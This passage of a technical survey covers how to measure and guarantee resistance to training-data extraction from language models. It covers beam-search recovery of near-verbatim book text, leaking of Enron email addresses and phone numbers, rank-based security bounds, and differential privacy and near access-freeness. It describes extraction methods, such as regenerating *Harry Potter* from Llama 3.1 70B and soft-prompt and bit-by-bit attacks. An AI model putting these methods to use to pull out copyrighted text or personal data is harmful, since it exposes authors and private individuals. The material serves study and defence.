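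Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure would be an impractical way to steal a book, because the attacker would need half of the text to obtain the other half and might have to sort through a thousand outputs for each passage without knowing which was right. In one case they tried a more practical method. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, with its own earlier output as the prompt. This produced a nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter*, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The only other help came from their program, which inserted a chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have ended the text.

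The researchers used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step and returns the best one at the end. If the model strongly prefers the true text throughout, beam search can follow it for hundreds of pages. Length is a much greater obstacle for sampling. Even if the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.99, sampling a 100,000-token book in full would take a number of queries with 437 digits. Beam search needs the model's probabilities, which are available to anyone running an open model but not to many customers of hosted services. The researchers caution that *Harry Potter* is an extreme case among the books they tested.

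### Adding up the near-matches

The probabilities so far are for exact copies. To include near-verbatim matches, a tester has to add up the probabilities of every acceptable version of the passage. There are too many to score one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, allowing just two substitutions in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion versions. The tester could instead generate samples and count the close matches, but reliably estimating a probability near 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

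*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that reduces the computation to that of about 20 samples. The search keeps 20 partial continuations at a time. At each step it extends each one with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and keeps the best 20. After the last token it returns all the candidates with their exact probabilities. The tester discards those more than five token edits away from the target and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

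The total is a lower bound because it omits any near-matches that the search dropped. For memorized text, the search should still find most of them. A token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten such tokens would bring a continuation's probability below 0.1%. Any 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% therefore contains at most nine such tokens, and the search concentrates on continuations of this kind.

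Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% probability of generating the exact text of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, so extracting it would take about seven queries on average. Counting near-matches as well raised the probability to at least 71.6% and lowered the expected number of queries to 1.4 or fewer.

Across 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the share that counted as extractable was:

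| Test | Exact copy | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Counting near-matches as well as exact copies raises the extraction rate under sampling by about 80%, to four times the rate in the usual greedy test. The rates stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text written after the model was trained.

The difference for a single passage can be much greater. In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages had less than a 0.1% probability of being extracted exactly from Llama 2 70B, but reached that threshold once Cooper and colleagues counted near-matches. Of these, 1,289 had an exact probability of zero, so by the formula no number of queries could extract them. Yet the average near-verbatim probability across the 1,606 passages was 8.6%. Some of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash in a passage with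 a near-verbatim probability of 77.7%. The near-verbatim figure is more sensible for a copyrighted novel, but for the Polish village it would count a wrong direction as a success.

Larger models had more of these hidden passages; the 7B version of Llama 2 had only 76. An exact-match test therefore understates the difference between small and large models, at least for this book.

The near-verbatim method gives a lower bound that becomes loose when probabilities are very small. For *The Da Vinci Code*, it found more text than the exact method within 100,000 queries. But at a budget of 3 × 10²¹ queries, it found 51.5% of the book, while the exact method found 68.5%. Every exact copy is also a near-verbatim match, so the true near-verbatim figure must be at least 68.5%, and the search must have missed at least 17% of the book.

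### Models that fill in blanks

The derivation assumes that the model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, often several blanks at a time and in an order that can vary between runs. The probability of a passage then depends on that order, so a single scoring pass is not enough to compute it.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to these models. The blanks may fall anywhere in the text, and p_z becomes an average over many randomly chosen ways of filling them. The formula for n stays the same. For 200 passages, estimates from 1,024 random patterns of blanks agreed closely with the success rates in 100,000 actual generations.

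The number of steps affects extraction. A model that fills several blanks at once chooses each token without the others as context, but in smaller steps it can use the tokens it has already restored. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed order, splitting the work into smaller steps never lowers the chance of an exact copy, provided that more correct context never makes the right tokens less likely. This assumption is plausible, and their experiments showed the expected trend, but it may not hold for every passage.

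The researchers then compared a diffusion model with a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters and trained on the same data. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before each of 3,000 email addresses in the Enron collection. For 213 of the addresses, the left-to-right model had at least a 50% chance of producing the address within 10,000 queries. The diffusion model met that threshold for 16 addresses when it filled one blank at a time, and for none when it filled all the blanks at once.

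Luo and colleagues conclude that diffusion models leak less personal information. The matched pair supports this, but a larger diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, leaked 179 of the email addresses and 23 of 3,000 phone numbers, while the small left-to-right model leaked 5 phone numbers. LLaDA was trained on about 150 times as much text, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two designs. Still, a developer can't count on the diffusion design alone to keep phone numbers safe.

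*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses the extended measure. With 3% to 10% of the tokens blanked out, it reports the share of passages that have at least a 50% chance of being recovered in 10,000 trials, and the share that have at least a 99% chance. The attacker in that test already has at least 90% of the text, so the results aren't comparable with those for an attacker who has the first half of a passage and wants the second.

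### What the formula takes for granted

The formula holds only if queries are independent and equally likely to succeed. A service that stored its answer to a repeated prompt would return the same failure every time, and one that blocked the account after fifty attempts would end the experiment early. Averaging over prompts can also mislead. If one prompt succeeds 10% of the time and another never does, an attacker who alternates between them needs about 20 queries on average, while one who uses only the second will never succeed.

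Each p_z also applies to only one prompt and one model, though real attackers can try others. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* reports that even unintuitive changes to a prompt brought out different training text, as did smaller models and earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Combining these attacks doubled the measured risk. A query count for a fixed prompt is therefore an estimate for that prompt alone, and an attacker who can try other prompts and models may need far fewer queries. The decoding method also affects the count. Cooper and colleagues note that beam search can often produce a near-verbatim copy in one attempt when sampling the exact passage would take about a thousand, so a security estimate has to consider the attacker's best decoding method.

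The attacker in these experiments also has the actual text that precedes the passage. Someone looking for a stranger's phone number probably doesn't, and p_z could be much lower with a less exact prompt. The published rates would then overstate the danger.

Most of the results come from models that simply continue a text. Cooper and colleagues left chatbots out of the book experiments because the method suits them poorly, so a query count from the underlying model can't be assumed to hold for the product built on it.

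Finally, the tester needs the probability of every token in the target passage. Anyone can compute these for an open model, but a hosted service that shows only the 20 most probable candidates for each token may omit one that the passage contains. If a service returns only text, the tester has no probabilities to multiply and has to estimate p_z by counting how often the passage appears. A passage with a probability of one in a million has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100,000 queries.

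## Can the difficulty be stated as a security level, as in cryptography?

An expected query count applies to one passage, one prompt and one set of sampling settings. Someone deciding whether a service is safe would rather have a single number that covers the whole protected collection and any settings the attacker chooses. Cryptographers have such a number for ciphers, called bit security. Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, describe the intuition that breaking a system with k-bit security should be as hard as a brute-force search through all k-bit keys.

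Liu and colleagues apply this idea to language models with a definition they call (l, b)-inextractability. A service meets it if extracting any run of at least l tokens from the protected collection takes at least 2^b independent queries on average. At (50, 20), for example, extracting any run of 50 tokens must take at least about a million queries on average. Longer runs need no separate rule, because a model can't produce one without producing its first 50 tokens.

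### From queries to bits

Cryptographers usually divide an attacker's cost, n, by the probability of success, p, and require n/p to be at least 2^b. For repeated queries, p is 1 − (1 − p_z)^n. If p_z is 10%, a single query gives a ratio of 10. Ten queries succeed 65% of the time, for a ratio of 15, and fifty succeed 99.5% of the time, for a ratio of 50. The ratio is lowest for a single query, where it equals 1/p_z, the expected query count. The level for one passage is therefore −log₂ p_z, and the level for a collection is the lowest among its passages:

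b = min (−log₂ p_z) = −log₂ (max p_z),

where the minimum and maximum run over all protected passages z.

Liu and colleagues equate this with min-entropy, which measures how hard a secret is to guess by the probability that the best single guess is right. If a quarter of users choose the most common password, the min-entropy is two bits, however varied the other passwords are. The match is slightly inexact because min-entropy describes a single probability distribution, while each passage here has its own prompt. Still, the easiest passage to extract sets the security level for the whole collection, just as the most likely guess sets the min-entropy.

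For a hard passage, counting the attempts needed for a 95% chance of success, instead of the average number needed, adds only about 1.6 bits to the security level. A 99% chance adds 2.2 bits.

Attackers can also change their approach after each failure. Liu and colleagues prove that this doesn't help if every query has at most a probability p* of success, whatever came before it. The probability that all n queries fail is then at least (1 − p*)^n, and no attacker can do better than one who repeats the best query n times. The proof is short because it takes p* as given. Finding p* is the hard part, since it has to be the maximum over every prompt and every setting the attacker could use.

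### What a token's rank tells a tester

Liu and colleagues find that maximum over settings by using each token's rank instead of its probability. Suppose the correct next token is ranked fifth. The four tokens above it are each at least as likely, and the five probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the fifth has a probability of at most 1/5. Changing the temperature doesn't alter the order of the tokens, and truncation removes tokens only from the bottom of the list, so no combination of these settings can give the token ranked r a probability above 1/r. Cooper and colleagues used the same reasoning to justify their search for near-copies.

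An attacker can get close to this limit by truncating the list to exactly r tokens and raising the temperature until those tokens are almost equally likely. The paper's main text describes this correctly, but the proof in its appendix mistakenly has the temperature going to zero, which would give nearly all the probability to the top token and almost none to the fifth. The bound doesn't depend on this mistake.

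The probability of a whole passage is then at most the product of 1/r over its tokens. In the example below, a ten-token passage has two tokens that rank second, one that ranks fifth and seven that rank first. The last column gives made-up but plausible probabilities at temperature 1 for comparison.

| Tokens | Rank | Highest possible probability | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1 | 1 each | 0.9 each |
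| Two | 2 | 1/2 each | 0.3 each |
| One | 5 | 1/5 | 0.05 |
| Whole passage | | 1 in 20 | 1 in 465 |
| Security level | | 4.3 bits | 8.9 bits |

No attacker who sends one request per attempt could reach the 1-in-20 figure for this passage. Reaching it would require a different truncation and temperature for each token, but a request normally applies one setting to the whole response. With five equally likely tokens at every position, the chance of getting all ten right is about one in ten million. An attacker could request one token at a time and change the settings in between, but would have to know each correct token's rank. An attacker who knew the ranks and had a list of the model's top candidates could read the passage from the list.

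Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker wouldn't know the ranks, and present the bound as a worst case. Their tests suggest that the bound is some way from what a single setting can achieve. The best truncation differed between two passages they tested on GPT-2, but the best temperature was 1 for both, far below the very high temperature that the bound requires.

### The estimator, step by step

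The tester runs the model once over each protected document and records the rank r of each actual token among the model's predictions, given all the text before it. A token scores 1/r if it is among the model's top m choices, and otherwise scores the probability the model assigns to it. The tester multiplies the scores over every run of l tokens, moving along one token at a time, and keeps the largest product in the collection. The negative base-2 logarithm of that product is b.

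Here m is the number of candidate tokens whose probabilities the service reveals, and Liu and colleagues often set it to 20. The estimate is a true bound over the sampling settings only if m covers the whole vocabulary, and Liu and colleagues call the version with a smaller m a practical estimate. For example, when m is 20, a token ranked 50th with a probability of 0.0005 gets a score of 0.0005, although the argument about ranks allows up to 1/50. This one token could make the estimate 5.3 bits too high.

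The same pass also shows which runs greedy decoding would return in full, because it does so exactly when every token in the run ranks first. A 1,000-token document contains 951 overlapping runs of 50 tokens, and generating each one separately would take 47,550 model steps, whereas a single pass gives the ranks for all of them.

### When any passage will do

So far the attacker has wanted one particular passage. Someone looking for any page of any protected book has more ways to succeed. If each of M passages has at most a 2^(−b) chance of appearing in response to a query, the chance that at least one appears can't exceed the sum, M × 2^(−b). Taking the negative base-2 logarithm gives

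b_any ≥ b − log₂ M.

A collection of 1,048,576 passages, each protected at 40 bits, might offer only 20 bits of protection against an attacker who will accept any of them.

The actual loss is probably much smaller. The sum is that large only if a single query maximizes the probability of every passage at once, but a prompt that makes one page of a novel likely usually makes the others unlikely. An attacker who sends the words that precede a passage is mostly targeting that passage. M also overstates the number of separate targets when the runs overlap. A 100,000-token book contains 99,951 runs of 50 tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 16.6 bits, but a single output that copies 60 consecutive tokens contains eleven of those runs.

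Near-copies are harder to cover because there are too many to bound one by one. Liu and colleagues assume that similar texts have similar probabilities. Under that assumption, they show that a defence that raises b far enough must also make near-copies less likely on average. They estimate how quickly probability changes with distance by fitting a limit, which 5% of sampled pairs violate. Exact and near-verbatim probabilities can differ widely under a fixed decoding rule. With top-40 sampling, the *Great Gatsby* passages whose exact probability was below 0.1% had an average near-verbatim probability of 8.6%.

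### What the measurements found

Liu and colleagues tested the estimator on models with public weights so that they could set m themselves. They compared it with earlier methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using about 900,000 runs of 50 tokens from Pile-CC, a public collection of web text. Hayes and colleagues' method, sampling from the top 40 tokens, found at most about 1.5% of the runs extractable, even with 100,000 queries, because it could not produce any run with a token outside the top 40. A larger cutoff includes more of these tokens but lowers the probability of the others, and the best cutoff changed with the number of queries. The lowest-ranked correct token in the data was the model's 126,122nd choice, and by the rank bound that token alone adds 17 bits.

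The rank-based estimate was higher than all of these, partly because a maximum over settings can't be lower than the result for one setting. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that anyone could extract that much. With two other changes, Liu and colleagues did find text that the usual tests miss. They supplied all the preceding text instead of a fixed-length prompt, and they checked every starting point instead of cutting the text into separate blocks.

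To see how much an attacker gains from access to Llama, they also estimated the difficulty of guessing ten-token passages without it. Choosing tokens uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary would take about 170 bits. Guessing by word frequency takes fewer, and using a different language model to continue the preceding text takes fewer still, around 10 bits for the easiest passages. With access to Llama, many passages took nearly zero. A ten-bit difference means about a thousand times fewer guesses, but part of it may come from Llama being a better predictor than the other model. The Wikipedia controls showed that predictability alone accounts for a good share of apparent extractions at ten tokens.

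Cooper and colleagues took thresholds for 50-token passages from matched books. Converted to bits, these thresholds put the most predictable unseen prose at 70 to 90 bits for Llama 3.1 70B. A 50-bit passage from a training book is therefore far easier to obtain than even the most predictable unseen prose, but it still takes about a quadrillion queries.

Training text was consistently easier to extract than text the model hadn't trained on. The gap was generally small for a GPT-2 model that Liu and colleagues trained further on the Enron emails, but it grew with passage length. Short passages from the two groups often overlap, and a short ending may repeat something in the prompt. Some unseen passages had very low security levels, so a low b alone doesn't show that a model memorized anything. Larger models generally had lower security levels than smaller ones.

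The Enron emails that were easiest to extract were either repetitive, such as form letters, or unusual, with wording that left the model few plausible continuations. Liu and colleagues infer that removing near-duplicates from training data could make extraction easier, because the remaining text would be more distinctive. They didn't retrain a model to test this, and duplicates also give a model more chances to learn a passage, so removing them could make extraction easier or harder overall.

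### How much further training helps

Liu and colleagues tested several defences on passages from BookSum, a collection of books used in summarization research. With the original Llama-3.1-8B, 20% of the passages were extractable at b = 32, meaning that each would take at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) queries on average to extract. The share was 0.4% for a version called Tulu 3, which other researchers had trained to follow instructions and then trained again with ParaPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer answers that don't copy its training text. Limiting how many token probabilities the service reveals lowered that to 0.03%.

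The 20% is less alarming than it looks because 4.3 billion queries cost about $10 million at the illustrative price of $0.0024 each, and the estimate assumes ideal settings for every token. The fifty-fold fall is still a large improvement in protection against an attacker who uses this kind of prompt. But ParaPO trains a model not to continue text word for word, which is the same behavior the estimator measures. The passages may remain in the weights, and some other prompt might extract them. The *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* experiments suggest that an attacker who can train the model further may also be able to bring them back.

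The gain from hiding probabilities is harder to interpret. With a smaller m, the estimator scores more tokens at the model's own probability instead of the higher 1/r, so the measured risk falls automatically. A service that hid its probabilities but let users choose the temperature and truncation would get the better score, even though an attacker could use those controls to make lower-ranked tokens more likely.

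Taking the controls away could matter far more. Greedy decoding always returns the 50-token passage discussed earlier, but sampling at temperature 1 returns it only once in 124 billion queries. Its security level is 0 bits if the attacker can choose greedy decoding, but about 37 bits on a service that fixes the temperature at 1 and doesn't truncate. For services like that, the rank bound greatly overstates what an attacker can do with a given prompt.

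### Does the bound cover every black-box attacker?

The definition is meant to cover any attacker who can only send queries. Almost no useful chatbot could satisfy it if it were taken literally, because an attacker who already has the passage can paste it into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. The test on OLMo 2 showed that a chatbot does this just as readily with text it has never seen. Repeating pasted text is not a leak, so the definition needs a rule about which prompts count.

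The estimator avoids this problem by using only one prompt for each passage, the text that precedes it in the document. It searches over sampling settings but not over prompts. Liu and colleagues justify this with an experiment on 200 Enron passages and GPT-2, which compared the full preceding text with shorter openings, an empty prompt, one repeated word, and prompts that a program had optimized over 72 steps. The full preceding text gave the highest average probability. The optimized prompts took hundreds of times more queries to construct and barely did better than the original 50 tokens.

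That is reasonable evidence about one small model and one collection, but it doesn't prove that no better prompt exists. An average can also hide passages for which another prompt works better, and *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) found some. The study scored the 32-token endings of 50,000 Pile-CC passages on three models trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained the 32, 64 or 128 tokens before the ending, either alone or preceded by the most or least relevant document in a collection of about 68,000. A passage counted as exposed if its ending had a probability above 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, equivalent to about 23 bits.

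Adding a document made extraction harder more often than easier. But on every model, some passages became exposed only when a document came first, so a test that used only the preceding text would have missed them. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 32-token prompts, 318 passages were exposed under at least one condition. Putting an irrelevant document before these lowered the median log-probability by the equivalent of 0.5 bits but raised the mean by 0.75 bits, so a minority of passages must have become considerably easier to extract.

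These were ordinary documents, not chosen to help an attacker, and someone searching deliberately might find better ones. But nearly all the changes were in passages already close to the threshold, and longer prompts made the results more stable. The estimator supplies all the preceding text, which probably reduces the problem, though Satvaty and colleagues only tested prompts of up to 128 tokens.

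Older work shows that some inputs extract more than the original text does. *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023) describes adding learned vectors (soft prompts) to the original text. This increased extraction in every case tested, by 5.3 percentage points in one comparison on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The advantage shrank as the original text got longer. *Ethicist* (2023) reports that a similar method did better than the methods it was compared with at every prompt length.

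A customer of a hosted service can't send such vectors, because they don't correspond to words and learning them requires access to the model's internals. They show that the original text isn't always the most effective input, but they don't refute a claim about black-box attackers. Whether some string of ordinary words would work as well is an open question. Better prompts also have limits. Cooper and colleagues point out that using a longer opening from the original raises the probability of memorized text but doesn't make every text extractable.

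The rank-based figure is therefore best read as a limit on what an attacker can achieve with a given prompt by changing the temperature and truncation. There is not enough evidence to call it a bound on every black-box attacker.

### One easy passage sets the level

Because b is a minimum, a single passage can determine it. If a collection has a million passages at 60 bits and one that greedy decoding returns word for word, its level is 0 bits. A developer could protect nearly all the other passages without changing that level. Any large collection that contains a software licence or a famous speech will probably have a level of 0 bits, at least for a model large enough to be useful.

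Liu and colleagues choose the worst case because a single extraction can do irreversible harm. That makes sense for a collection of passwords or medical records, where each item matters to somebody, but less so for a library, where a model that can recite one paragraph gets the same level as one that can recite every book. The distribution is more informative for a library, and most of their experiments report it. The minimum would not show the fall from 20% to 0.4% if even one passage remained at zero.

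Any figure also has to include the length l, because every model scores close to zero on short enough runs, which include phrases such as "at the end of the". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the highest possible level is about 15 bits per token, or 748 bits for 50 tokens. A model's actual level will be far below that, because real prose is much more predictable than a random string.

### How far the comparison with cryptography goes

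Cryptographers still disagree about how to define bits of security. Lee, in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage*, gives pathological examples that are problematic for Micciancio and Walter's definition and proposes a different one. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, work out how the competing definitions relate for tasks in which an attacker must tell two things apart, such as an encrypted message and random noise. The dispute matters less for extraction, which is a search for something specific, because the probability of success is a standard measure for searches.

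The more important difference is where the numbers come from. A cipher's security level depends on the assumption that no attack is much faster than the best one known. This assumption is credible because many people have tried to break the cipher and published their failures. The designer can choose a longer key to make brute force harder, and because the key is random, nearly all keys are about equally hard to guess.

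For a language model, b comes from measuring one set of weights on one collection with one kind of prompt. Nobody chooses it in advance, and it can range from zero to hundreds of bits between passages on the same page. An attacker doesn't have to solve any widely studied problem to find a better prompt. Liu and colleagues also argue that differential privacy, which formally limits how much one training record can affect a model, doesn't by itself keep b high.

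A 40-bit result for a model doesn't offer the same assurance as a 40-bit key, even though both correspond to about a trillion guesses. If the cipher is sound, no known method finds the key faster than guessing, but a better prompt might lower the model's figure to 20 bits. Updating the weights can also change the figure, so a developer who publishes a level has to measure it again for each new version.

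## Can a minimum number of queries be guaranteed?

Unlike a measured security level, a guaranteed minimum number of queries would have to hold for prompts nobody has thought of yet. Differential privacy, the best-developed approach, is meant to provide such a guarantee by restricting how the model is trained.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record in the training data can affect the trained model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

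Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's influence and adding random noise during training. A smaller ε means stronger protection. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) uses the example of a population count to explain that, at ε = 0.1, adding a person's record makes any particular result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. The guarantee holds however much computing power the attacker has.

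Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, convert this into a limit on guessing secrets. Let p₀ be the attacker's chance of guessing a secret without the model, and p₁ the chance with it. For a single secret, Liu and colleagues state the limit as

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ.

When δ is zero, this follows from Bayes' rule. Training is at most e^ε times as likely to produce the observed model if the guess is right as if it is wrong, so seeing the model can multiply the odds that the guess is right by at most e^ε.

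At ε = 1, a prior chance of one in a million rises to at most one in 368,000. If every guess is a separate try with that chance, the attacker needs at least about 368,000 guesses on average. If the prior chance is 1%, the minimum is about 37. The table gives the minimum for other values.

| Chance of guessing without the model | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 368 million | 6.7 million | 45,400 |
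| 1 in a million | 368,000 | 6,700 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 37 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

These are guesses at the secret, not queries. The guarantee covers the weights and everything computed from them, so it holds even if the attacker sends a billion queries before each guess. In that respect it is stronger than a guaranteed minimum number of queries. An attacker who can rule out wrong guesses does somewhat better than the table shows. With a million equally likely secrets and ε = 1, the bound allows such an attacker a 50% chance of success after about 269,000 guesses, compared with 500,000 without the model.

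Even a small δ limits the guarantee, because the formula adds δ to the attacker's chance of success. With δ = 0.00001, the guaranteed minimum can't exceed 100,000 guesses, even for a 128-bit identifier that nobody could otherwise guess.

Most real secrets are also easier to guess than random numbers. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the largest ε that would keep an attacker's advantage, (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀), at or below 5% for the most guessable secret of each type. It was 17.8 for a random nine-digit number and 2.37 for names in the Enron emails. For nine-digit passwords it was only 0.25, because so many people choose 123456789. Developers often use an ε of 10 or less as a rule of thumb, but an ε of 10 would meet the 5% limit only for the random number.

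In a test on GPT-2, fine-tuned with differential privacy on 100 invented secrets, an attack to recover the secrets fell well short of the bound at ε = 10. But an idealized attack on noisy data came very close to the bound for uniformly random secrets, so the GPT-2 result doesn't mean the bound is too pessimistic.

### What counts as one record

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, and the developer decides what a record is. It could be a document, everything one user wrote, or a block of a few hundred tokens. If a record is a block, a novel contains hundreds of records, and protecting each block gives only a weak guarantee for the whole novel.

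Repeated text causes a similar problem. If a passage appears in k records, removing it changes all k, and the effective ε is up to k times as large. At ε = 1, a secret with a prior chance of one in a million is guaranteed to take at least 368,000 guesses if it appears in one record, but only 46 if it appears in ten. Swanberg and colleagues state the general condition that records must be independent of one another. Web text does not meet this condition, even after a developer removes exact duplicates, because edited copies remain.

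### Private training and predictable text

Liu and colleagues argue that differential privacy addresses a different problem from extraction. It limits distinguishability, which is how well an attacker can tell whether a given record was in the training data, whereas extraction depends on how often the model outputs the text. They prove that low distinguishability doesn't imply low extractability.

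The proof compares two upper bounds. With δ = 0, an attacker trying to tell which of two records the model trained on has an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The reconstruction bound limits the chance of extraction. At ε = 1 and p₀ = 50%, the advantage is at most 46% and the chance of extraction is at most 73%. The extraction limit is higher whenever p₀ exceeds (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1), which is 24% at ε = 1. But that limit may be higher than any model reaches, so the comparison alone can't establish that extraction stays easy.

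More simply, the conclusion holds because differential privacy keeps p₁ close to p₀ but can't make p₀ small. If a model never trained on the protected text, ε is zero for that text. Yet if the text is a calendar or a stock phrase, half of the model's continuations might still match it, and an attacker would need two queries on average.

Being able to detect that a passage was in the training data also doesn't mean that anyone can extract it. Training might raise a passage's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. Someone with access to the probabilities could then detect that the model was trained on it, but nobody could extract it by sampling. Most of what Llama 3.1 70B memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* is like this.

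This distinction also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, predicts extraction. Liu and colleagues found a stronger correlation for tests that use the model's raw confidence in a text than for tests that first adjust for how hard the text is to predict, because the adjusted tests measure how much training raised the text's probability, not the final probability.

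In their own experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with differential privacy. This lowered the extraction rate, but tightening ε didn't reduce it by orders of magnitude and helped least for ten-token runs. One would expect this if much of the remaining text was predictable from the start, though they didn't isolate the cause.

A limit on the gain from training gives the owner of a private phone number nearly what they want, but it is less useful to the publisher of a famous book.

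### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, put the limit on outputs instead of weights. They compare the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work in question. A model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work, prompt x and output y,

log₂ [p(y | x) / safe(y | x)] ≤ k.

No output can then be more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from the safe model. This limit applies only to the outputs, so the weights could still contain the entire training set.

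The definition implies a minimum query count. If the safe model produces a passage with probability 2^(−s), the protected model produces it with probability at most 2^(k−s), so an attacker needs at least 2^(s−k) queries on average. For example, if the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of one half, s is 50. With k = 10, the passage then has a security level of at least 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion queries.

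Vyas and colleagues build such a model by splitting the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and training a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If only one model has memorized a passage, the lower probability comes from the model that never saw it. In their simplest example, each model outputs its own protected text half the time, and the combined model outputs neither text. The method doesn't require adding noise, and the combined language models in their experiments predicted text slightly better than the originals.

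They also tested a variant on small images. It rejects any output that is too much more likely under the full model than under the two half-models. They added many copies of two images to the training data, and the ordinary model reproduced both. After filtering, neither appeared in 2,000 samples. The guaranteed k was large, about 501 bits, but they estimate that a safe model would produce one exact image with a probability of around 2^(−7680). That leaves more than 7,000 bits of protection against an exact copy. A near-copy would be much more likely, and they don't estimate by how much.

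For a language model with 350 million parameters, k averaged 0.23 bits per token, while the uncertainty about the next token averaged 3.2 bits. Over 50 tokens, the difference would be about 150 bits. But these are averages over ordinary training text. k is largest on memorized passages, where a guarantee is most needed, because one model assigns the text a high probability and the other doesn't.

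### Several prompts, or one good description

The query count above assumes that the attacker needs the whole passage in a single response. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows how a passage can instead be extracted one bit at a time. In its example, a safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, and a second model answers the prompt "j" with the jth bit of its training data. Each of the second model's answers is at most twice as likely as it would be from the safe model, so k is only 1. Yet 2,000 queries are enough to extract a 250-character passage at eight bits per character. A smaller k doesn't prevent this, because the model can favor the right bit only slightly and the attacker can still find it by repeating each prompt and taking the majority answer.

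The example shows that a limit on each response doesn't guarantee a limit on a whole conversation. However, nobody would build this model on purpose, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may work well in many natural settings.

Cohen's other counterexample needs only one prompt. Suppose the training procedure stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and returns the work whenever someone enters that description. The half-model that has the work gives it a probability of 1 and everything else zero, while the other half-model gives the work a tiny probability. The combined model takes the lower probability for each output, which is tiny for the work and zero for everything else. Rescaling turns that tiny probability into 1, so the combined model outputs the work every time.

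This doesn't contradict the theorem by Vyas and colleagues, because their construction allows k to vary with the prompt. If the safe model's chance of producing the work is 2^(−150), k can be 150 for this prompt, and the theorem then guarantees only that the chance of producing the work is at most 1, which rules nothing out. Relying on the guarantee requires knowing k for the worst prompt, which can't be determined from the average k.

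Cohen reviews some experimental evidence of the same weakness, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators with this kind of protection. When the prompt was the target image's original caption, which was only a few words long, a single query copied the image 0.40% of the time, and repeated queries raised that to 13.64%. Cohen considers the first figure more damaging because it shows that a prompt containing nothing protected can produce a copy at a rate that isn't negligible. But the experiment fixed the share of outputs to accept instead of fixing k, so it didn't test the original method exactly.

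Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran make a broader objection, which Cohen quotes. They argue that differential privacy and near access-freeness are too strict in some cases, because they restrict the use of facts, ideas and works in the public domain, and too lenient in others, because protected wording may survive in copies, adaptations and quotations elsewhere in the data. The leniency is the more serious problem for a guaranteed query count. If the "safe" model has seen a long quotation from the work, s may be close to zero, and a small k then gives no protection.

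### Proposed repairs

Cohen's repair covers a user's entire interaction with the model, however many prompts it includes. It compares the real world with a "clean room", in which the developer removed the work and everything derived from it before training. If training satisfies differential privacy and at most one training item derives from each protected work, then any user's chance of ending up with a given work is at most e^ε times the clean-room chance, plus δ. The coin-flip attack fails because this limit applies to the final result rather than to each response.

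The guarantee is weaker for someone who wants to avoid copying any work at all. If the training data give access to N protected works, and the user would copy with a probability of at most β in the clean room, the real chance is at most

(e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ.

If ε = 5 and N = 200,000, and someone writing a wedding toast will accept a 10% risk, this formula requires β to be about 3 in a billion and δ to be far below 1 in 200,000. Cohen's figure for β is one in a million, apparently because it leaves out the factor e^ε. The difference matters because Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion.

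Preparing the data is harder still. Cohen thinks that ensuring no two items derive from the same protected work would be feasible but expensive for a collection of tens of thousands, and hopeless for the training data of a large general-purpose model. The repair is therefore more realistic for fine-tuning on a small collection, and it doesn't cover what the model learned before fine-tuning.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) instead sets a limit, K, on how far the model's probabilities for a whole answer can diverge from those of a safe model. It does this by limiting the divergence at each token, with limits that add up to no more than K. This provably keeps the whole answer within K because the divergence of a sequence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

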